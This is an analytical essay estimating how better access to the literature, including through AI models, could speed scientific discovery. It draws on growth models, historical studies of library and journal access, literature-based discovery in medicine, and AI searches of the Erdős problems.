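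If the stock is 100 ideas and better search raises φ from 0.5 to 0.6, the number of reachable ideas rises from 10 to about 16, and the number of combinations rises from 1,024 to about 59,000. The table gives one researcher's discoveries with β set to 1.

| θ | Discoveries at φ = 0.5 | Discoveries at φ = 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 15 | 40 | 2.7 |
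| 0.5 | 62 | 484 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 1,023 | about 59,000 | 58 |

Combinations rise 58-fold in every row, but discoveries rise that much only if nearly every combination is worth having. When θ is near zero, discoveries rise in proportion to reachable ideas. The table shows that search and prediction reinforce each other. Raising θ from 0 to 0.1 adds 44% to discoveries at the lower φ and 82% at the higher one. A model that is good at both finding papers and predicting which findings belong together should therefore increase discoveries by more than the two improvements would separately.

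### Lasting and temporary gains

Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls towards zero as the stock of ideas grows, because the space of combinations eventually becomes too complicated for any method of prediction. The long-run growth rate is then again λn/(1 − φ), which does not depend on β or θ. Better search raises φ and therefore long-run growth. With λ at 0.75 and n at 1%, moving φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the growth rate from 1.5% to about 1.9%. Better prediction raises growth only temporarily, though it leaves the stock of ideas permanently larger.

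Agrawal and colleagues chose this assumption partly because, if θ stays even slightly above zero, growth must eventually accelerate without limit. With φ at 0.5, θ fixed at 0.1 and a constant number of researchers, growth slows until the stock reaches about 530 ideas and speeds up from then on. With θ at 0.01, the turning point comes at about 53,000 ideas. They offer no data on whether θ falls, so the claim that complexity eventually dominates remains a judgement.

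Even if complexity dominates, the distinction between temporary and lasting gains may not help with a forecast of ordinary length. The table shows a field that has been growing at 1.5% a year. In one row, search raises φ from 0.5 to 0.6, and in the other, better prediction raises β enough to give the same first-year jump. Both rows set θ to zero and the starting stock to 100.

| Improvement | At once | After 20 years | After 90 years | In the long run |
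|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better search (φ) | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Better prediction (β) | 2.4% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.5% |

After 20 years, nobody could use growth figures to tell the two apart. The gains fade slowly here because the number of researchers grows by only 1% a year. In Bloom and colleagues' version, research effort grows by about 5% a year, so the gains would fade faster, with more than half of a temporary gain gone within 14 years.

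### What value should φ take?

There are several reasons not to assume that an AI model that has read everything has a φ of 1, or close to it. With λ at 0.75 and n at 1%, the formula gives growth of 7.5% a year at φ = 0.9 and 75% at φ = 0.99, and it has no finite answer at φ = 1.

The φ that economists estimate from data differs from the φ of access because it combines the help researchers get from earlier work with fishing out and anything else that makes research harder as knowledge grows. It can therefore be −2.4, even though the share of knowledge a person can reach is never negative. If the estimated exponent equals access minus a drag from fishing out, in line with how the two effects add in Benjamin Jones's formula, raising access by 0.1 would lower b from 3.4 to 3.3 and raise long-run growth by 3%, compared with 25% in the example above. With b starting at 1.8, the value that allows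 for the falling average ability of researchers, the gain would be 6%. Even raising access from 0.5 to 1, which is perfect access, would add only 17% with b starting at 3.4 and 38% with b starting at 1.8.

But b varies widely by field. For chips, b is 0.2, so the same 0.1 reduction would halve it and double long-run growth. By this reasoning, better reading should matter most in fields where fishing out is weak.

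The size of the first jump also depends on what counts as one idea. In the example, discoveries rose 1.6 times because the stock was 100. If each of the 36 million articles in PubMed is an idea, a φ of 0.5 gives a biologist 6,000 of them, which is plausible for one person, since someone reading ten papers a week would take eleven or twelve years to read that many. But raising φ to 0.6 would then multiply discoveries by 5.7, and raising it to 1 would multiply them by 6,000. AI systems can already search tens of millions of papers, and biology hasn't sped up by anything like that much, so either papers are the wrong unit for ideas, θ = 0 is too generous, or access matters much less than the equation assumes. Because A has no defined unit, the model can be used to rank improvements but not to calculate the size of the initial gain.

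Access to knowledge has also jumped before. Agrawal and colleagues give Google as an example of a tool that raises φ, and Google Scholar opened in 2004. According to figures they quote from the economist Robert Gordon, US total factor productivity grew by 1.03% a year from 1994 to 2004 and by 0.40% a year over the next ten years. This is weak evidence, because productivity depends on much else and might have grown even more slowly without search engines. But it suggests that finding papers can become much easier without a visible increase in productivity growth.

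Teams already supply much of the access that one person lacks. In Agrawal and colleagues' extended model, a team of m people who know different things can reach m × A^φ ideas. In the example, two people with 10 ideas each can reach 20 between them, more than the 16 that better search gives one person. When θ is zero, the pair makes exactly as many discoveries together as apart. At θ = 0.1, they make 30 together and 20 apart. An AI model could let one person do what now takes a team, but the gain would be in labour and coordination, because teams could already reach the same combinations.

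If everyone consults the same AI model, people's knowledge will overlap more. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a team whose members all know the same things acts like one person. Separate groups might also pursue the same suggestions from the AI, which would lower λ. If λ fell from 0.75 to 0.6 while φ rose from 0.5 to 0.6, long-run growth would stay at 1.5%.

Mi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain*, describe another way for access to backfire. In their model, AI condenses the literature and people create new ideas from the result. Condensing eases the burden of knowledge but discards some findings that would later have proved useful. Faster progress in AI raises each researcher's productivity when condensed knowledge is either scarce or very abundant. In between, in what they call the AI trap, it lowers productivity because researchers lose more from the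 missing findings than they gain from the lighter burden. They derive this from assumed equations rather than estimating it from data. They also assume that only human brains create new ideas, which is hard to maintain now that models have solved many open mathematical problems. The risk from condensing still applies wherever scientists read AI summaries instead of the papers.

Finally, an AI model may have a paper and still fail to use it. Agrawal and colleagues define access broadly, as whatever a researcher knows or can find when needed, and they assume that all of it is available to combine. AI agents often fall short of that, as they did in the search test over three million papers and in Gamow Labs' test of laboratory decisions. Forecasters should estimate φ for such a system from how much of the literature it uses on a real problem, which will be far less than the amount in its training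 data.

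## What happened when scientists gained or lost access to the literature

The economists' equations imply that better access to knowledge raises the rate of discovery, but we can't use them to estimate the size of the first jump, because nobody can say what counts as one idea. Wars, governments and philanthropists have several times changed what some scientists and inventors could read but not what others could read. A forecaster can measure the effect of access more directly by comparing the two groups.

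The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2005) thinks that this kind of access helps to explain the Industrial Revolution. In his view, the pace of invention depends both on how much a society knows and on how easily people who need a piece of knowledge can find out that it exists, get hold of it, understand it and decide whether to trust it. He argues that this became easier as learned societies, public lectures and informal meetings spread, so craftsmen could use natural philosophers' findings and philosophers could learn from workshops. In a doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, Koschnick tested the idea on texts from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. The links between theoretical and practical knowledge strengthened throughout the period, and patents that closely resembled scientific writing were more innovative than others. This fits Mokyr's account, though better inventors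 may simply have read more science.

### The break in international science after 1914

The clearest loss of access came with the First World War, when scientists in the Allied countries and in Germany and Austria stopped receiving each other's journals on time. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used the entry stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each issue to measure the delays. One German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication before the war, and about 500 days after publication in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918. The Allies kept German scientists out of most international conferences in the early 1920s, and the boycott formally ended only in 1926.

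The other side's recent work soon made up a much smaller share of scientists' references, falling by about 85% compared with research from their own country. Scientists went on citing the other side's prewar papers as before, so hostility can't explain much of the drop. Most scientists had probably not seen the new papers.

The war disrupted everyone's research, so Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had depended on enemy research with those who had not. Their data cover 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. Germany led the world in biochemistry, and before the war 32% of American biochemists' references to frontier research (papers that became some of the most cited in their subject) were to work from the enemy camp. For American biologists the figure was 6%. After 1914, the biochemists' output in leading journals fell by 33% relative to the biologists'. Physicists in Italy,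 who depended on the enemy camp more than almost anyone, published 55% less than scientists in a field that had cited only its own country's frontier research.

When access was cut off, output fell at least twice as much for scientists who had relied on the top 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. Highly productive scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as less productive ones. In fields like American biochemistry, scientists had about a one in a thousand chance each year, before the cutoff, of writing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination, and the estimated drop in that chance was just as large. This estimate rests on only 234 nominees.

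These figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly output responds to access. If references to the other side's best papers fell by 85%, American biochemists lost about 22 percentage points more of their frontier reading than the biologists did. Their output fell by a third, which is more than this loss. But the war also stopped conferences and made letters and visits difficult, so lost reading can't account for the whole drop.

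Iaria and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The result held when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, when they allowed for each country's war deaths, and when they compared fields within the United States. The evidence is weaker on two points. Scientists who had relied on research from allied countries, where the delays were shorter, lost about half as much, but the difference was not statistically clear. The most affected scientists had still not caught up by 1930, although by 1927 German journals were reaching Harvard almost as fast as before the war. Either a period without access does lasting damage, or something besides the journals was holding these scientists back.

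### Cheaper books and nearer libraries

In 1942, during the Second World War, the US government took over German-owned copyrights and began issuing six-month licences that let American publishers reprint German science books. The books' average price fell by 25%, according to the American Economic Association. Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, studied the effect on later research. They tracked English-language citations to 283 German books on chemistry and mathematics from 1920 to 1970, according to NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018). In a brief for the Cato Institute, they describe a control group of Swiss books in the same fields, which the programme didn't cover. They also compared each German book's English-language citations with its citations in other languages.

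Citations to the reprinted books rose sharply. The reprints reached less wealthy libraries, and citations rose most in the places that acquired them. Biasi and Moser found the same pattern in new PhDs and in patents that used knowledge from the books. This is good evidence that price had kept people from using the books, but it is a poor guide to how many extra discoveries followed, because a chemist who could now afford one German handbook may have cited it in place of another.

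Research on patent libraries comes closer to counting inventions. Before the internet, inventors had to go to the patent office in Washington or one of a few designated libraries to search the full text of US patents. There were 20 of these libraries in 1975, and the patent office added more until every state had at least one in 1997. Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the areas around the new patent libraries with the areas around other libraries in the same state that held government documents but no patent collection. They estimate that patenting within 15 miles rose by 8% to 20%, with a preferred estimate of 18%, or about 3.2 extra patents a year per 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles, roughly the limit of a day's commute.

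The details suggest that reading was the cause. Most of the extra patents used words that were new to the area but already familiar in patents elsewhere in the country, as one would expect if inventors were picking up distant ideas. The gain was largest in chemistry, where patents contain specific information that other chemists are known to read. The average quality of patents didn't fall. Libraries had to apply for the collections, so an ambitious librarian in a booming town could have produced the same pattern, but only by correctly guessing the year local patenting would rise. An earlier version of the study, Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2018), reported that the boost disappeared once the internet arrived, which means a nearby library no longer gave an advantage. The comparison can't show whether patenting everywhere else had risen to the same level.

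Ordinary public libraries, whose collections weren't chosen with inventors in mind, had a smaller but still noticeable effect. Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 of them across the United States between 1883 and 1919. In *Knowledge Access*, Berkes and Nencka (2020) compared towns that built one with towns that qualified for a grant and applied but never built. Patenting in the towns with libraries rose by 7% to 11% over the next 20 years. The towns that never built may have been less well run, which would exaggerate the effect.

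### Coffeehouses

Knowledge also spreads outside print. Mokyr counted coffeehouses among the places that made useful knowledge easier to reach, and Bounadi and Oehlen (2026) tested this claim for seventeenth-century London in *Coffeehouses and the Rise of Science*. London's first coffeehouse opened in 1652, and for a penny a craftsman could sit down with a Fellow of the Royal Society. John Houghton, a Fellow, wrote in 1701 that a curious person could learn more at a coffeehouse in one evening than from a month of reading.

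Bounadi and Oehlen mapped every recorded coffeehouse, scientific instrument shop and "mathematical practitioner" in London's 162 parishes. The practitioners were applied scientists who taught mathematics, wrote about it or made instruments. In the January draft of the study, they estimated that after a parish's first coffeehouse opened, its number of practitioners roughly doubled and its number of instrument shops rose nearly fivefold. A parish can gain practitioners from neighbouring parishes, so the effect on the whole city must be smaller. In the October version, they used a model of the city to estimate that effect, and attributed 31% of London's applied scientists between the 1650s and the 1690s to coffeehouses.

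Some of these scientists would probably have emerged without coffeehouses, which opened in busy commercial districts at a time when demand for navigation and surveying was rising. But Bounadi and Oehlen found that parishes with and without coffeehouses had followed similar trends beforehand. The gains also went mainly to people with weak family ties to Oxford and Cambridge, who had the most to gain from places open to the public.

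Some of what people learned in coffeehouses was not in any book. In January 1684 Robert Hooke, Christopher Wren and Edmond Halley met at Garraway's Coffee House and argued about the force that keeps the planets in orbit. Hooke said he had found the law but never produced a proof. Halley went to Cambridge to ask Isaac Newton, who replied that he had already solved the problem and later sent Halley a manuscript that grew into the *Principia*. Halley could not have found Newton's result by reading, because Newton hadn't published it.

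### Online journals

The most recent large change in access was the move of journals to the internet. Evans (2008), in *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, used a database of 34 million articles to study how citations changed as journals went online between 1998 and 2005. When more issues were available online, authors cited fewer and newer articles, and concentrated their citations on fewer journals. People leafing through a bound volume come across papers they weren't looking for, which happens less when they search for a topic or follow links to papers that others have cited. Evans concluded that online search is more efficient but may speed up consensus and narrow the range of ideas that scientists build on.

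The paper drew several replies. Harnad (2008), in *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research?*, separated the question of free access from that of online access in general. The distinction matters because readers gained convenience but no new knowledge when their library bought online access to a journal it already held on paper. Other critics disputed the trend and reported that citations had become less concentrated between 1900 and 2007. Both findings could be true, since citations may have spread out over the century for other reasons even as digitising journals concentrated them. One reply accepted the narrowing and suggested that a narrower focus might be more efficient. Evans measured citations, not discoveries, so his result can't settle that point or add a number to the estimates below. But it shows that easier access can change which papers scientists use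 as well as how many they can reach.

### A range for the response

The effects are easier to compare as multipliers on output. A gain of 18% is a multiplier of 1.18. For a loss, the multiplier is the factor by which output would have to rise to recover, so a fall of 33% gives 1/0.67, or 1.49. If coffeehouses accounted for 31% of London's applied scientists, the city had 1/0.69, or 1.45, times as many as it would have had without them.

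| Change in access | Outcome | Effect | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie libraries | Patents over 20 years | up 7–11% | 1.07–1.11 |
| Patent libraries | Patents within 15 miles | up 8–20% | 1.08–1.20 |
| London coffeehouses | Applied scientists | 31% of the total | 1.45 |
| War and boycott, American biochemists | Papers in leading journals | down 33% | 1.49 |
| War and boycott, Italian physicists | Papers in leading journals | down 55% | 2.2 |

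A reasonable range is 1.07 to 1.5. The Italian physicists fall outside it because they were an extreme case, compared with a field that had cited only its own country's frontier work. The two highest figures in the range include the effect of conversation and personal contact, which a forecaster interested in reading should partly discount. A defensible single value is 1.2, the top of the range for patent libraries, because professional scientists probably depend on the literature more than the average inventor does.

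To use the range, a forecaster also needs s, the share of a field's output that comes from people whose access really improves. If r is the multiplier for those people, the multiplier for the whole field is

m = 1 + s × (r − 1)

Suppose a field makes 100 discoveries a year and half of them come from people who gain access. If r is 1.2, the field would make 110 a year. At the low and high ends of the range for r, it would make 103.5 and 125. If everybody already has good access, s is close to zero and m is close to 1, which is one possible explanation for why the patent library effect disappeared.

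This is a multiplier on the yearly rate, so it describes a lasting gain. The studies support a lasting gain only loosely, because a 20-year average, such as the one for Carnegie libraries, could come from an early burst that faded.

### Why AI may fall outside the range

The people in these studies already knew how to use the knowledge they gained or lost. American biochemists had the training and laboratories to build on German results, and lacked only the latest journal issues. When a model finds a cardiologist a useful paper in polymer physics, the cardiologist may be unable to judge it, so the gain could be smaller than the range suggests. But a model can also explain the paper and answer questions about it, which a library could not do. That makes it more like a coffeehouse, where people can question each other, although the model's knowledge comes from print.

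Most researchers at well-funded universities can also open nearly any paper they want. Iaria and colleagues point out that the main difficulty with access today is finding the frontier research among the millions of papers published every year. A model that did this well would help scientists much more than one that only returned longer lists, because it would give them the top 1% of papers, whose loss did the most damage after 1914. In the search tests of early 2026, the best models missed most of the papers they were looking for, which suggests that s and r should both start low and rise as models improve.

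All the estimates compare people who gained access with people who didn't, whereas AI models are available to almost everyone at once. Some of an inventor's gain from a nearby patent library may have been a slower rival's loss, and that part disappears when the rival has the same library. One way to allow for this is to treat better access as adding researchers, who partly duplicate each other's work. With the exponent of 0.75 used for duplication in the growth equations, a multiplier of 1.2 for everyone becomes 1.2^0.75, or about 1.15, and the range of 1.07 to 1.5 becomes 1.05 to 1.36. On the other hand, if people in the control areas built on the extra patents, the comparison understates the total gain.

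The studies counted papers, patents, citations and people, and none measured anything that had to pass a clinical trial. They therefore give little support for multiplying 50 new drugs a year by 1.2 to forecast 60. The range is also hard to check against current data, because language models increase the number of papers by making them easier to write, whether or not anyone has read more.

A library also lets scientists choose what to read, whereas a model chooses for them and often condenses what it finds, which is the risk behind the AI trap. Evans's result suggests that search alone can narrow what scientists read, and AI may narrow the topics they choose as well. Opening a library could hardly have pushed the multiplier below 1, because it took nothing away from anyone, but a model could do so if scientists consult it instead of the papers.

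## Estimating how many answers lie unread in published papers

The multiplier of 1.2 from the patent libraries raises a field's rate of discovery year after year. Reading the whole literature may also bring a one-off gain, whose size depends on B, the stock of discoveries that somebody could make from papers already in print. The earlier example assumed a stock of 300. Researchers have come close to counting this stock for one famous list of mathematical problems. For medicine, the evidence is two well-documented cases and a small random sample.

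Some unread answers are forgotten answers, which have been published but are unknown to the people who need them. The rest are undrawn conclusions, which follow from findings in separate papers that nobody has put together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, introduced the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986, and Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues use it for both kinds in an overview for the OECD. A forecaster should count the two separately, because finding a forgotten answer saves people from repeating work, while drawing a conclusion for the first time is a new discovery.

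### Fish oil and magnesium

*Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes Swanson's method as looking for pairs of literatures that are "complementary but disjoint". The two have no articles in common, and the researchers in one are unaware of the other. If papers in one show that A affects B, and papers in the other show that B affects C, then A may affect C, and perhaps nobody has noticed.

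Swanson's first case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off the blood flow to the fingers. Patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily, and fish oil contains a fatty acid that thins the blood and makes platelets less likely to clump, according to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*. Fish oil was A, the state of the blood was B and Raynaud's was C. Nobody had proposed the treatment before Swanson published the medical argument for it in 1986.

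Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues at Albany Medical College then ran a trial in which they gave 32 patients either fish-oil capsules or olive oil and timed how long cold took to stop the blood flow in a finger. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time rose from 31 to 47 minutes, according to *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, five of 11 on fish oil stopped having attacks in the test, compared with one of nine on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another illness did not benefit.

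Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented the trial as support for his method, but it was small and its statistics were borderline. The Albany group also justified it by the known effects of these fatty acids on blood vessels, and reported results within two years of Swanson's argument, so they may well have had the idea without him. In that case, his reading barely sped up the discovery.

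In 1988 Swanson listed eleven indirect connections between migraine and a lack of magnesium, but part of the answer had already been published and forgotten. Swanson (2011) explained in *Literature-based Resurrection of Neglected Medical Discoveries* that a German doctor, H. Vosgerau, had reported in 1973 that magnesium injections quickly ended attacks in ten patients. Only two articles cited Vosgerau in the next fifteen years. After Swanson drew attention to Vosgerau's paper and two other early reports, 57 articles cited them in a decade, and all but two of those also cited Swanson.

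Later trials gave conflicting results. Peikert and colleagues, in *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), gave 81 adults magnesium or a placebo for 12 weeks. By the last four weeks, attacks had fallen by 41.6% with magnesium and 15.8% with the placebo. Pfaffenrath and colleagues planned a similar trial of 150 patients in *Magnesium in the prophylaxis of migraine* (1996). According to *Dietary Modulation of Migraine*, they reported on 69 patients and found no benefit, as 28.6% of those on magnesium improved by at least half, compared with 29.4% on the placebo. The two trials used different magnesium salts and doses, which may explain some of the difference.

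Swanson proposed the link between magnesium and migraine from published papers alone, and 38 years later, pooling the trials still hasn't settled whether it holds. *Magnesium and Migraine* describes a 2015 review of four trials that called the evidence limited and a larger 2016 analysis that found a clear benefit, although some of its trials combined magnesium with other substances. The 2026 analysis in *Nutritional supplements for migraine prevention* estimates that magnesium prevents 0.82 attacks a month, with a range from 2.03 fewer attacks to 0.13 more.

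### False leads and hit rates

Swanson had Raynaud's and suffered from migraines, according to *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text*, so he began with good questions and some sense of which answers were plausible. A program without that help does much worse. When *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* ranked every concept that shares intermediate terms with each disease, fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine.

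Later programs improved on this. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* used only records from before 1988 and ranked magnesium first for migraine, while earlier methods had ranked it between fifth and twelfth. These are weak tests, because the developers knew the right answer and could adjust their methods until it ranked first.

In 2019 Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues found a way to test predictions that nobody had picked in advance. They trained a program called Word2Vec on 3.3 million materials science abstracts. It gives each word a list of 200 numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. Chemical formulas count as words, so the researchers could rank materials by how similar their lists were to the list for "thermoelectric", meaning able to turn heat into electricity. To check the ranking, they hid the abstracts published after a given year and looked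 at what chemists did next.

The 50 top-ranked materials were eight times as likely as a random material to be the subject of a thermoelectric study within five years. They were only three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, an electronic property that thermoelectrics need, so much of the eightfold advantage came from ruling out unsuitable materials. Three of the five materials ranked highest in 2009 were found to have measurable thermoelectric properties within about a decade. But the main test measures which materials chemists chose to study, and the program may have detected trends already under way in their research.

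Language models can do some of the sifting. *SKiM-GPT* describes a system that starts from A–B–C links found by counting which terms appear together. It retrieves abstracts for each link, discards off-topic ones and asks a language model how well the rest support the hypothesis. On 14 hypotheses about diseases, genes and drugs, its scores agreed closely with those of four biologists (κ = 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model can therefore judge published evidence much as an expert does, but both can be wrong if the evidence is. Newer agents, such as FutureHouse's Robin and Google's AI co-scientist, also propose experiments to test a link.

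Before these systems, literature-based discovery yielded little. Smalheiser and colleagues count about 25 specific hypotheses that its practitioners had published by around 2021, fewer than one a year since 1986. Laboratories tested and confirmed some of them. Few biologists ever used the tools, so the figure is weak evidence of how many connections exist. Smalheiser and colleagues also note that the more surprising a connection is, the less likely it is to be true, a trade-off that better software doesn't remove. If one steroid helps patients with COVID-19, a similar steroid probably will too, but researchers don't need a program to suggest it.

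### The Erdős problems

Mathematics offers much better counts, because people have written down its open questions and experts can usually agree on whether a paper answers one. On 31 October 2025, Thomas Bloom's list of Paul Erdős's problems had 1,105 entries, of which 685 were open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave GPT-5 every open problem and told it to search the internet for a solution. They report in Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, that the search found the ten old solutions OpenAI announced that October and noteworthy partial progress on ten other problems. The model's references were generally accurate, though it sometimes exaggerated partial results.

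Google DeepMind followed in December with Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, and ran it on the 700 problems then open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that it returned 212 possible answers. Human graders could settle 200 of them. Of those, 137 were wrong and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant. Eight of those 13 problems already had published solutions. Aletheia had cited five of these solutions itself, and had worked out answers to the other three problems that people later found in older sources.

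The remaining five solutions seemed to be new. Nine had seemed new until the team and outside experts searched the literature harder, which Feng and colleagues call the longest and most arduous step of the project. They also think it very plausible that mathematicians found these five solutions years ago and never thought them worth publishing.

Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, started a public register of AI's contributions to the list. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, counted its entries, which run to 30 June 2026. These are the categories that bear on reading:

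| Category | Problems | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Literature search | 77 | AI helped to look for earlier or related work |
| Building on literature | 37 | AI worked with little human help, from comparable work that people already knew |
| Alongside literature | 24 | AI worked with little human help, and people found comparable work afterwards |
| Standalone | 57 | AI worked with little human help, and nobody has found comparable work |

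A problem can appear in more than one row, and the register mixes full solutions with partial, unverified and incorrect ones. The 77 is therefore an upper limit on the number of forgotten answers AI had found by then. The standalone count will probably fall, since a problem moves to the row above when someone finds an older solution. AI produced results on 81 problems for which nobody previously knew of comparable work, and people later found such work for 24 of them (about 30%).

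None of these counts gives a success rate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because nobody records the failed attempts. Tao says many of the easier problems have never received serious attention, according to The Decoder.

### Scaling up from a sample

Few fields have a list that enthusiasts will search from end to end. A forecaster can instead draw a random sample of n questions from a list of N, search the literature for existing answers and have an expert read each one found. If k questions have answers, the share is p = k/n and the backlog is about N × p. The usual 95% range for the share is

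(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Suppose a field has 2,000 open questions, and an expert checks a sample of 200 and confirms that published papers already answer eight of them. That is 4% of the sample, with a range of 2.0% to 7.7%. Published papers would then answer about 80 of the field's open questions, though the number could be from 40 to 155.

No search finds everything, so the sample needs a second search with a different tool. Fisheries biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond the same way, by netting it twice. Suppose the sample contains B answers and each search finds a fraction c of those not yet found. The first search then finds cB answers and the second finds c(1 − c)B, and these two counts determine both c and B. If the first search found six of the eight known answers and the second found the other two, then 1 − c is 2/6, c is 2/3,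 and B is nine. The estimate for the field rises to 90, with a range of roughly 45 to 175.

Ninety answers, far fewer than the 300 in the earlier example, would equal about eleven months of the field's normal output at 100 discoveries a year.

The Erdős list needs no sampling, because both sweeps covered all of it. The October sweep found ten answers, and December's found eight more to problems that, judging by their numbers, were already on the list in October. These counts give a c of 0.2 and a B of 50. If December's count includes only the five solutions that Aletheia cited, c is 0.5 and B is 20. Both estimates assume that the two sweeps were equally good at finding answers, which is doubtful, and the small counts make them less reliable still. Together with the register's upper limit of 77, though, the estimates suggest that between 3% and 11% of the problems marked open in October 2025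 already had an answer in print.

The estimate depends as much on experts checking each answer as on the arithmetic. In *Rebuilding a Field's Open-Problem Catalog from the Literature*, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026) had a language model compare 1,150 open problems in database research and in AI with the titles and abstracts of recent papers. The model reported that papers had solved seven of the problems and refuted 34. When Mandarapu and Kunkunuru checked these 41 verdicts by hand, they found nine correct, 30 partly correct and two wrong. Only one of the seven reported solutions answered the problem's central question, and none of the 34 reported refutations disproved an open problem. The model's most common mistake was to treat evidence that current methods fail as proof that no method can succeed.

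Counting all the model's claims as correct would have overstated the number of problems already solved in published papers sevenfold. The corrected figure, one in 1,150, is far below the share for the Erdős problems. The model read only abstracts, so it would have missed any answer that appeared only in the body of a paper. But these are also young fields whose curators follow the literature closely, so fewer answers may have gone unnoticed.

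Another limitation of lists is that they contain only questions someone thought to ask, and nobody had asked whether fish oil helps Raynaud's. Swanson tried to get around this by sampling possible connections. He drew diseases and substances at random from the medical index, removed terms that would not work in a title search, and looked up all 846 pairings of the remaining 47 diseases and 18 substances. Five pairs met his test of neglect, which was that at most five articles dealt with the pair and few others had cited those articles.

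The full index allows over 300 million pairings. If the same proportion of terms were kept after editing and the same share of pairs were neglected, there would be about half a million neglected pairs. That number is useless as an estimate of B because the index lists many substances under several names, and Swanson had not checked whether any of the five findings was true or worth having. There is therefore no credible count of the conclusions that nobody has drawn. A forecaster can only note that they would be in addition to the forgotten answers and that each would need its own test.

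### What makes a backlog large

Answers are easiest to miss when they are in another field and described in different terms. Erdős problem 515 concerns an integral along a path. A 1984 paper settles it by proving a more general result about subharmonic functions, without mentioning Erdős or his question. GPT-5 could match the ideas, but a search for the words in the problem would have been unlikely to find the paper.

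Results are also easy to miss when they are old or not in English. A 1961 paper answers problem 1043 in a side comment between two theorems. The main work behind that answer is in a 1959 paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained to Sawhney and Sellke. Vosgerau's migraine report was also in German.

Indexing often fails because papers cover more than their titles suggest. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page survey of problems that has been cited about 700 times, and nobody could easily tell which citing papers dealt with the problem. Authors sometimes forget their own work, too. The Fields medallist Martin Hairer contributed a problem to First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished mathematics, without remembering that his own website had once carried a partial proof, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math*.

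Some answers also go unnoticed because they attract little interest. A 1981 paper solved Erdős problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seem not to have noticed. Feng and colleagues suspect that AI keeps rediscovering old solutions to Erdős problems because the solutions were too simple to attract attention when humans found them. Backlogs may therefore be largest among the least important questions, in which case a forecaster who counts all answers equally will overstate the gain.

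Famous problems are unlikely to have forgotten solutions, but more specialised lists still include some problems that have already been solved. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, dropped a question in group theory after a second review because the answer was already in the literature.

### Why the stock runs down

When Sawhney and Sellke located a solution, Bloom's list could mark the problem as solved, which left fewer forgotten answers to find. Failed searches help too. Bloom, Tao and others began to post notes on the website saying that models had looked for a solution and found nothing, which Bubeck and colleagues call a "soft certificate" that none is in print. Researchers can then start on such a problem with less worry that it is already solved.

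Models may still find the unread answers in several rounds. Aletheia found answers that GPT-5 had missed two months earlier, and models with access to more scanned books and foreign journals should find more. New papers add unread answers only slowly, because most fields publish only a small fraction of their literature each year.

Reading can quickly turn undrawn conclusions into hypotheses, but those hypotheses must then wait for tests. Models could find all the unread connections in medicine within a few years, leaving a long queue of candidates like magnesium to test.

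### Errors in the published record

A model's conclusions can be no better than the papers it draws them from. Some mistakes can be detected from a paper's text alone. Nuijten and colleagues (2016) used a program to recompute over 250,000 statistical results in psychology journals from 1985 to 2013. Half the articles that reported such results contained at least one p-value (the usual measure of statistical significance) that didn't match the other numbers given with it, and one in eight contained an error large enough that it may have changed the conclusion. A careful model can catch these errors and give such papers less weight.

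An AI model that only reads papers can't catch a result that looks sound but fails when somebody repeats the study. The Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats, and the effects in the repeats were on average half as large. Begley and Ellis (2012) reported that scientists at the drug company Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with six.

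Errington and colleagues (2021) repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers in cancer biology and, unlike Amgen, published their methods in full. The typical effect was 85% smaller than in the original, and 46% of the effects passed more replication tests than they failed. The team had planned to repeat 193 experiments, but none of the original papers gave enough detail to do so without asking the authors. A model that had read all these papers would have lacked the same details.

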